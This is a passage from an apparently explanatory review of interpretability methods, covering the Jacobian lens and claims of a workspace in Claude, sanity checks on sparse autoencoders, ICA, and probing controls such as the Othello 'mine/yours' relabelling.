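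The early boundary has better support, because an experiment that didn't use the lens also found a change there. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured where the resulting activation lay between the activations for each country alone. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Hoel reads this as the model simply settling on one interpretation, which could happen without a workspace.

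The researchers also compared how J-lens vectors were arranged at different layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three distinct blocks, which matched the proposed stages. Hoel considers this important because the researchers fitted the lens separately at each layer, so the method did not guarantee three blocks. But Gurnee and colleagues report more gradual changes in some other models, and say that sampling only 25 layers made the divisions look sharper than they were. Hoel also cites someone else's analysis of open models, which found no clear division into three, though he cautions against relying on it too much.

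### What the average favours

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an August analysis of the lens, asked when an average Jacobian is the same as an ordinary regression. They treat the average of the present and later final activations as a function $f(h)$ of the current one. The best linear fit to that function has the slope

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

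If the activations follow a multidimensional bell curve, a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that $W^*$ equals the average Jacobian.

The function $f(h) = h^3$ shows why the condition matters. Its derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If $h$ instead clusters tightly around both 1 and −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the regression slope is about 1.

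Nanda explains the lens's advantage by contrasting it with regression. A regression from activations about basketball to the final layer also picks up whatever the model usually computes next about basketball. The Jacobian measures how the final layer changes when a concept becomes slightly stronger, so it should pick up less of that later processing. Under Yan and colleagues' condition, the two methods would give the same matrix, so this contrast would disappear.

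Real activations do not meet the condition. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that a few coordinates reach extreme values that would be vanishingly rare under a bell curve. The ridge lens that He and colleagues fitted by regression also often gave different results from their Jacobian lens on the same activations, although the two may have had somewhat different targets. The equality is best understood as a special case that shows what the Jacobian lens would become if activations were simpler.

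Yan and colleagues also derived the errors that arise when the condition fails or the network is not linear. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. The lens's readouts in the first third of Claude could therefore be uninformative because the approximation is poor there, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues leave open. Early layers are not always unreadable, however. In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, the Jacobian lens could separate dogs from cats as early as the first layer of GLM-5.2.

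Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians that the lens averages. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one nearby, while others involved a few positions that affected, or depended on, many others. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs increased the average number of places where the lens showed an expected intermediate concept from 18.7 to 22.1. The researchers also tried leaving out the effect of each position on itself, hoping to separate the lens's ability to show these concepts from its ability to predict the next token. Both abilities got worse, and the average number of places fell to 15.0.

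Ostrow and colleagues describe more directly which directions the lens favours. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the size of its averaged response as

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a push along $v$. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the response is across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). A direction whose effect reverses between two passages, like the one that raised and then lowered the score of "spider", has a $\rho_c$ of 0 over those passages because its effects cancel in the average.

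One test of the theory used small transformers trained to track three hidden variables that persisted for different lengths of time. The lens recovered the variables in order of persistence, as predicted. A related test changed the averaging to favour effects that alternate from token to token, and the lens then gave most weight to faster-changing variables. The same network can therefore appear to contain mainly lasting topics or mainly rapid changes, depending on how the researcher averages.

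The Jacobian lens favours directions that have lasting effects and grow through later layers, and several of the proposed signs of a workspace are close to these criteria. In Claude's middle layers, the same word tended to stay at the top of the readout from one position to the next, which Gurnee and colleagues took as evidence of persistent, abstract content. They also found that the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which they took as evidence of broadcasting. Because of how the lens selects directions, part of each result would be expected even without a workspace.

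The J-space accounts for at most 10% of activation variance, but this is not good evidence of limited capacity either. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the average can account for almost any share of the variance.

The lens can still find suitable directions only if the model has them. If a concept affected the output differently in every context, averaging would nearly cancel its effect, so a strong average effect is a property of the model. Swapping unspoken steps also tests whether the model computes with those directions.

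### Replications on open models

Nanda separates the claim that models have a working memory for intermediate results from the claim that this memory is a global workspace. He calls the evidence for a working memory overwhelming, though he already suspected that models had one. He expresses no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 passages and repeated some of the experiments.

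| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model will report | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Four or five bands, less distinct than in Claude |
| Multilingual questions and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Questions with an unspoken step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step |
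| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The clearest failures on Qwen were in the experiments that provide the best evidence on Claude. On questions with an unspoken step, the result fit the one-step alternative. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to experimental error or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for multi-step reasoning still comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

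Results from other open models provide some support. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on questions whose unspoken step was a phrase. Swapping the directions for these phrases moved the models towards answers that matched the replacement phrases. This shift does not by itself rule out Nanda's one-step alternative.

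Gong and colleagues mainly wanted to overcome the lens's limit of one token per direction. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The unspoken step is "black hole", but the Jacobian lens could show only "black", at rank 8. They had the model complete such fragments into phrases, built a direction for each phrase, and ranked the phrases against the original activation. With the Jacobian lens, this method put the expected phrase in the top ten on 36.6% of 2,400 questions. The success rate was much higher when they added the expected phrase to the candidates, so the main difficulty was proposing the phrase.

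The vocabulary also affected what Nanda and his colleagues could find in Qwen. Qwen's vocabulary includes the token 什么意思, Chinese for "what does it mean", and the lens often showed it on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from this and three similar tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, although removing their directions had little effect. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations. A lens limited to single English tokens would have no label for them, so someone comparing top tokens might wrongly conclude that only Qwen has them.

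### How a lens can win with filler tokens

A self-described beginner tested the Jacobian lens on two versions of GPT-2 and found that it did worse than the logit lens at every layer of one and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's next token. This is weak evidence against the workspace claim, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of their three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. In the GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions later, which is closer to its purpose, but both models were small, with 124 and 355 million parameters.

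A variation on this test shows that a lens can beat the logit lens even when its top tokens are all generic. The tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the average Jacobian, and the resulting lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries mostly involved two coordinates that have extreme values in GPT-2 whatever the text is about.

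A lens that returns filler can score well by rank because common tokens are often correct. Suppose a lens ignores the activation and always ranks tokens by how common they are. If half of the model's predictions are among the 50 most common tokens, the median rank of the correct token will be 50 or better. A lens that responds to the activation but often ranks the correct token in the hundreds could score worse. Researchers comparing lenses by rank can check for this by scoring a fixed list of common tokens the same way and counting how many different top tokens each lens produces.

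## Do sparse autoencoder features come from the model, the data or the dictionary?

Vocabulary lenses work poorly for concepts that have no token of their own. A sparse autoencoder avoids that limit by learning its directions from the activations. But training produces a dictionary for almost any set of vectors, and many of its latents will be easy to name. A named latent may reflect something the model computes, a pattern in the text that even an untrained network preserves, or just one of several equally good ways to divide up the same activations.

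### What the training objective assumes

An SAE's encoder computes a strength for every latent, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c)$. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the directions and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise the average of $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, the reconstruction error plus the penalty on active latents. Researchers usually fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Among newer designs, TopK replaces the penalty with a limit, keeping only the $k$ strongest latents for each token. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

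All of these designs build on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the further premise that accurate and sparse reconstruction will lead to the model's own features. The training objective measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, so it doesn't test either idea. The result is always a sum of a few directions, whether or not the model works that way.

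Suppose a model represents the time of day as an angle, with activations spread evenly around a circle. The activations vary continuously and don't divide into separate features. A TopK SAE that uses one latent at a time, with twelve directions spaced 30 degrees apart, would still explain about 98% of the variance. Each latent would respond to a two-hour stretch of the day and would be easy to name. Turning all twelve directions by 10 degrees would give different latents with exactly the same error and sparsity.

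### Similar scores from untrained networks

If latents reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a random network should look much worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of each model. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original matrix. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A third used the model's actual weights from before the first training step.

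A separate language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge which tokens activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar.

A control experiment suggests why SAEs find interpretable latents in random networks. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. In the random networks, by contrast, a token has the same input vector every time, even if that vector is untrained. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "after" from an untrained network, and such a latent is very easy to explain.

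Random layers can also preserve sparse structure. If $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$ with few nonzero $a_i$, multiplying by any matrix $M$ gives $\sum_i a_i (M f_i)$, which has the same coefficients but new directions. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network even made Gaussian noise easier to describe with a few latents. Some of the apparent structure may come from the architecture, though Heap and colleagues leave open how much.

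Another measure, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and higher for one whose activation is spread more widely. It rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, which suggests that the trained models had latents for something more general than individual tokens. High entropy alone isn't enough evidence of learning, because the control with changing token vectors also had high entropy, and its latents made little sense. A latent is better evidence if it responds to many tokens and an explanation can still predict which ones.

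The interpretability scores distinguish trained models from random ones better in some settings. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than the trained versions, and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts need not be sparse in the input. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning by itself, while a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces.

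A high average over 100 latents isn't evidence of learned computation when a random network of the same size gets one too. SAEs may still learn something from trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Two networks could have the same average even if a minority of the latents in one of them depend on training.

### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had a frozen random decoder, so only the encoder could learn. The second had a near-random decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The third had a frozen random encoder, so training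 could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They then tested how well the latents identified concepts such as a text's topic or language. For each concept, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. They also tried to edit facts by copying some latent values from one word to another. A good edit from "Paris" to "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris. The editing score averages success on the targeted fact and on the facts that should stay the same.

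| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's first abstract, from February 2026, reports that the baselines match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The random decoder scored 0.69 on probing and 0.55 on editing, and the near-random decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs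 per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

Chance accuracy in the probing test is 0.50, so the SAE with a random encoder, at 0.64, achieved more than 60% of the fully trained SAE's gain over chance. This result is the clearest measure of what searching through latents can achieve, because the encoder's directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by luck. The random decoder's 0.69 is harder to attribute to luck, because probing uses the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and this SAE's encoder was trained. Its "random" decoder directions were also drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they already contained information about the data.

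The baseline for editing should be about 0.50, because an edit that changes nothing always fails on the targeted fact and always succeeds on the others. One of the random-decoder SAEs for Llama failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE for that layer scored 0.527, and the fully trained SAEs for a later layer of Gemma scored about 0.51. Full training barely beat making no change at those layers, so a near-tie with a random baseline there is little evidence about the dictionary.

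In the middle layer of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoder scored well for editing, and the one with a near-random decoder matched it. The significance of this match depends on how much a decoder direction can learn while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than one in $10^{315}$ that any starting direction lies that close to a given feature, so a latent under this constraint could almost never represent the feature exactly.

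Partial matches are much easier than exact ones. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. By comparison, the best chance match to a given direction among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.10. Latents can also match a feature more closely in combination: if 16 latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with it and their remaining parts are unrelated, their sum has a cosine of about 0.95 with it.

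Tightening the limit to a cosine of 0.95 with the random starting directions reduced the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. When the decoder was kept fixed at the same kind of random directions, the editing score was 0.56. Most of the gain over doing nothing therefore came from letting the directions move. The near-random decoder is evidence that small learned adjustments are enough for good scores, which is a weaker result than random directions doing as well as learned ones.

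Korznikov and colleagues originally concluded from the baselines and a synthetic test that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a later version, they describe the findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The baselines support this narrower conclusion better. If a test can't distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one, a high score doesn't show whether the learned dictionary found the model's features.

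### A test with known features

The synthetic test can check for missed features directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

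When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. In this set-up, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without the rest. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 samples and hardly affect the average error. The features in a dictionary therefore depend on how often concepts occur in its training text as well as on whether the model represents them.

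Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU also failed when every feature was equally common. Each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this simpler setting and 43% in the harder one. Recovery is therefore possible with this basic objective, and a small change in how the SAE limits its active latents can greatly affect how many features it recovers.

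The simulation is also harder than a real model in one respect. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. With 20 features active, overlap alone would give about 40 inactive features a larger inner product with the activation than the strength of a typical active feature. With 160 equally strong features active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives about five out of 73,728. But the simulated features occur independently, and real ones often don't. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 100 active latents, the average best cosine between a true feature and a latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK, although both explained about 90% or more of the variance.

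Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success is specific to simulated data, because its frozen versions were again competitive with full training on Gemma. But this comparison uses the same scores that failed to separate learned dictionaries from partly random ones, so it can't show whether TopK recovers more of a real model's features.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If several dictionaries fit equally well, as in the circle example, which one training produces may depend on its random starting point. Another test is therefore to change only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, training SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions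 both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 30% of latents were shared in an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in an SAE with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M.

Different runs may find different latents because a model has more features than an SAE has latents, but the runs do not sample evenly from a common pool. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each Pythia run had an independent 42% chance of finding any given latent again, only about 1% of the latents in one SAE would be missing from all eight others. Instead, some latents appear in almost every run, while many others rarely reappear. The latents that activated least often were the least likely to reappear, which is consistent with SAEs missing rare features in the synthetic data.

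Latents that two SAEs don't share can still have clear meanings. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but one unshared latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had an explanation score of 0.87. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. The best match by chance in a dictionary of that size is about 0.16, so the pairing gave this latent no real counterpart. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature.

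The 30% figure depends on the SAE's design and training. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or used more latents at a time, and rose with longer training, so stopping early may explain some of the disagreement. SAEs trained with the older penalty on $\sum_i z_i$ agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. TopK had good recovery in the synthetic test, where the data were sums of a few fixed directions and the dictionary had the right size. With real activations, both conditions may fail, which could explain TopK's poor agreement between seeds.

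Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features a model uses. Two dictionaries could contain the same information but divide it differently. For example, one might have a single latent for legal citations where the other has separate latents for courts, dates and country names. Their result mainly undermines claims that depend on how a dictionary divides the information, such as a count of how many features a model has for a topic.

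Sharing a random seed can also make SAEs agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that another group was able to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 because of this shared seed. Korznikov and colleagues provide a plausible mechanism. In one of their SAEs, most decoder directions were still close to their starting points when reconstruction had almost stopped improving. Two SAEs that start from identical directions can therefore stay similar for reasons unrelated to the model.

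### A dictionary without a sparsity limit

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older way to learn directions without labels. It first rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, then looks for a rotation in which the distributions of the individual coordinates are as far from a bell curve as possible. A coordinate that is near zero for most tokens and large for a few fits this criterion well. Unlike an SAE, ICA can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions.

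In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. As a control, they projected a million activations per layer onto 32,768 random directions and measured the kurtosis of each projection. The random directions gave nearly bell-shaped distributions, directions from public SAEs gave heavier tails, and ICA directions gave the heaviest.

ICA's lead over random directions is close to guaranteed, because heavy tails are one of the main departures from a bell curve that it can find. The SAE result is more informative, since SAEs aren't trained to maximise kurtosis. Neither result shows that the model learned the structure. A direction that responds equally to one token in 1,000, and is zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of about 1,000. Single-token latents like those Heap and colleagues found from a random network could have heavy tails for that reason. Liu and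 Han also found that the components with the highest kurtosis tended to need the least context, and one of their examples responds to the word "after".

Annotators labeled 142 of 150 randomly sampled ICA components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels by writing new sentences that should or should not activate each component, and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. This is a much stronger check than finding a pattern in the top examples, which Bolukbasi and colleagues could do even for random directions in BERT. But it doesn't test whether the model uses the component or learned it in training.

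The same kind of testing revealed problems with some SAE labels. A public website describes one Gemma latent as responding to "positive affirmations and encouragement". When Liu and Han gave the model a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel and beauty, the latent's activation was 99.5. It fell to 77.0 when they changed the woman to a man, and to 40.75 for a man passionate about cars, football and video games. The latent's activation seems to depend partly on gendered descriptions, which its label doesn't mention.

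Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the closest SAE direction, and most of the matches were moderate. Their examples from Gemma had cosines from 0.09 to 0.73, where 0.09 is about the best match expected by chance in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. At low cosines, the nearest SAE latent was usually inactive on the text that most activated the ICA component, while closer matches often responded to the same token. The two methods therefore find some of the same structure, which makes that structure less likely to be an artefact of either objective. But both methods fit the same activations from the same kind of text, so the shared structure could still come from the data.

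Differences between ICA components and SAE latents can look like facts about the model. In a sentence about depositing a check at a bank, some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the strongest SAE latents mostly responded to one word or a short span. The ICA components could suggest that the model represents a lasting financial context, and the SAE latents that it represents a series of separate events. Liu and Han attribute the brief responses to the SAE's sparsity limit, which forces latents to compete at each token. An SAE alone is therefore poor evidence that a model represents a passage as a series of brief features.

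ICA identified concepts from a few directions about as well as public SAEs did, with no more components than the model has dimensions. A large dictionary may raise probing scores by luck, as the random encoder did, but a good score doesn't require one.

### Similar features in different models

If training on language gives models common features, SAEs trained on different models should recover similar arrangements of directions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents whose activations correlated on the same text and compared the two sets of decoder directions. One of their measures, SVCCA, is based on correlations between linear combinations of the coordinates in each set. The SVCCA score was 0.70 between middle layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, compared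 with 0.009 after they shuffled the pairs.

A second measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195. Stretching and shearing change these distances but have little effect on SVCCA. The models may therefore share an arrangement of latents only after a fairly flexible linear map, which is a weaker similarity than one might infer from the SVCCA score alone.

Both scores also cover only a selected group of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and pairs with no top token in common. They then kept only one-to-one matches, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. Shuffling these pairs tests whether the matching matters, but two latents for the same word would pass even if they shared nothing else.

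To test whether sparse text alone could produce the similarity, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a version in which they had randomised all weights except the embeddings. The similarity was very low, which suggests that SAEs on trained models share some structure that random networks lack, even though the usual interpretability scores can be alike for trained and random networks.

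Only about 1% of the latent pairs passed the filters, which makes the comparison less decisive. The researchers trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones they used elsewhere. Two such SAEs for the trained model, differing only in their random seed, had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at matching layers, so part of the low similarity may come from poor dictionaries. The test also compares a trained network with a random one, whereas comparing two separately randomised networks would show more directly how much similarity the text alone can produce.

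## When does a probe find what its labels and training put there?

With a sparse autoencoder, the naming comes after training. With a probe, the researcher names the property and labels the examples first. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to give the correct labels a high probability. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers between the activation and the answer.

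As in the earlier refusal example, high accuracy on new examples shows only that the property is decodable. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve all of the input.

### Random networks and random labels

Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave an early warning in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the states of LSTMs, an older type of language network. Probes on an LSTM with random weights came within 3 percentage points of probes on the best trained one. On a finer grammatical labelling task, with 1,327 possible labels, the gap was 8 points.

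Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their labels. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than giving each word its most common label. Probes also identified neighbouring words most accurately from the untrained network's states. A random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it, and a probe with enough examples can learn to map that information to the labels.

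Hewitt and Liang designed a direct test for memorisation, called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

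| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the second could have scored nearly as well on almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Its mistakes also suggest that it computed part of the answer itself. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names.

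Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network. But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Probes on the second layer seem to rely less on recognising individual words.

Later papers questioned the use of random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while the control task always gives it the same label, so the tasks differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, although other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. Random labels are easy to learn when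 the activation makes the word easy to identify, so low selectivity can reflect the activation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Memorising the labels makes this description longer, so the measure reflects the probe's effort as well as its accuracy.

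A control task detects only the shortcut it was built around, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that activations encode a property than Barez and colleagues take it to be. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

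### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Even without memorisation, the choice of labels can determine what a probe appears to find. The best-known case is a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained to predict a legal next move in the board game Othello, in *Emergent World Representations*. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million random games, without the board or the rules, yet only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal.

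Li and colleagues then probed the network for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only about 7 points better than on a randomised network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network had an internal model of the board and that its form was nonlinear.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, and "yours" otherwise.

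| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter so much, suppose that an activation stores two numbers for an occupied square. One, $o$, is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. The other, $t$, is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is their product:

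| Owner ($o$) | To move ($t$) | Colour ($o \times t$) |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | Black (+1) | black (+1) |
| mine (+1) | White (−1) | white (−1) |
| yours (−1) | Black (+1) | white (−1) |
| yours (−1) | White (−1) | black (+1) |

A linear classifier computes a score $ao + bt + c$ and outputs "black" if the score is positive and "white" otherwise. The scores for the two black rows are $a + b + c$ and $-a - b + c$, which add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive for both to be right. The scores for the two white rows also add up to $2c$, so $c$ cannot be positive if both are right. Every linear classifier therefore gets at least one of the four rows wrong, and the score $o + t - 1$ gets only the fourth wrong.

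Ordinary training does not even reach three out of four. If the four cases are equally common, the usual loss is lowest when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, which is equivalent to guessing at random. Such guessing roughly accounts for the 75% in the results. Always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, by Li and colleagues' count. A probe that correctly identified every occupied square but guessed the colour of each disc would score about 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%. The linear probe for colour had apparently learned little except which squares were empty.

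A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers itself. For these four cases, colour equals $|o + t| - 1$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network had combined them.

Several results suggest that the network computes with "mine" and "yours". Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so ownership is more useful than colour for predicting legal moves. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. When they changed the owner of a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

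Li and colleagues had achieved nearly the same result (0.12 errors) by editing activations through their nonlinear probe for colour. In any one position the turn is fixed, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, and both edits are meant to produce the same board. For the same reason, a linear probe for colour should work well if it is trained only on positions where Black moves next.

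The result seems solid. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes the same improvement from the new labels, even in a network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. However, the baseline for the new labels is too easy to beat. In Nanda and colleagues' test, the probe on a random network scored about 35%, which is worse than always answering "empty".

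### Does the architecture make features linear?

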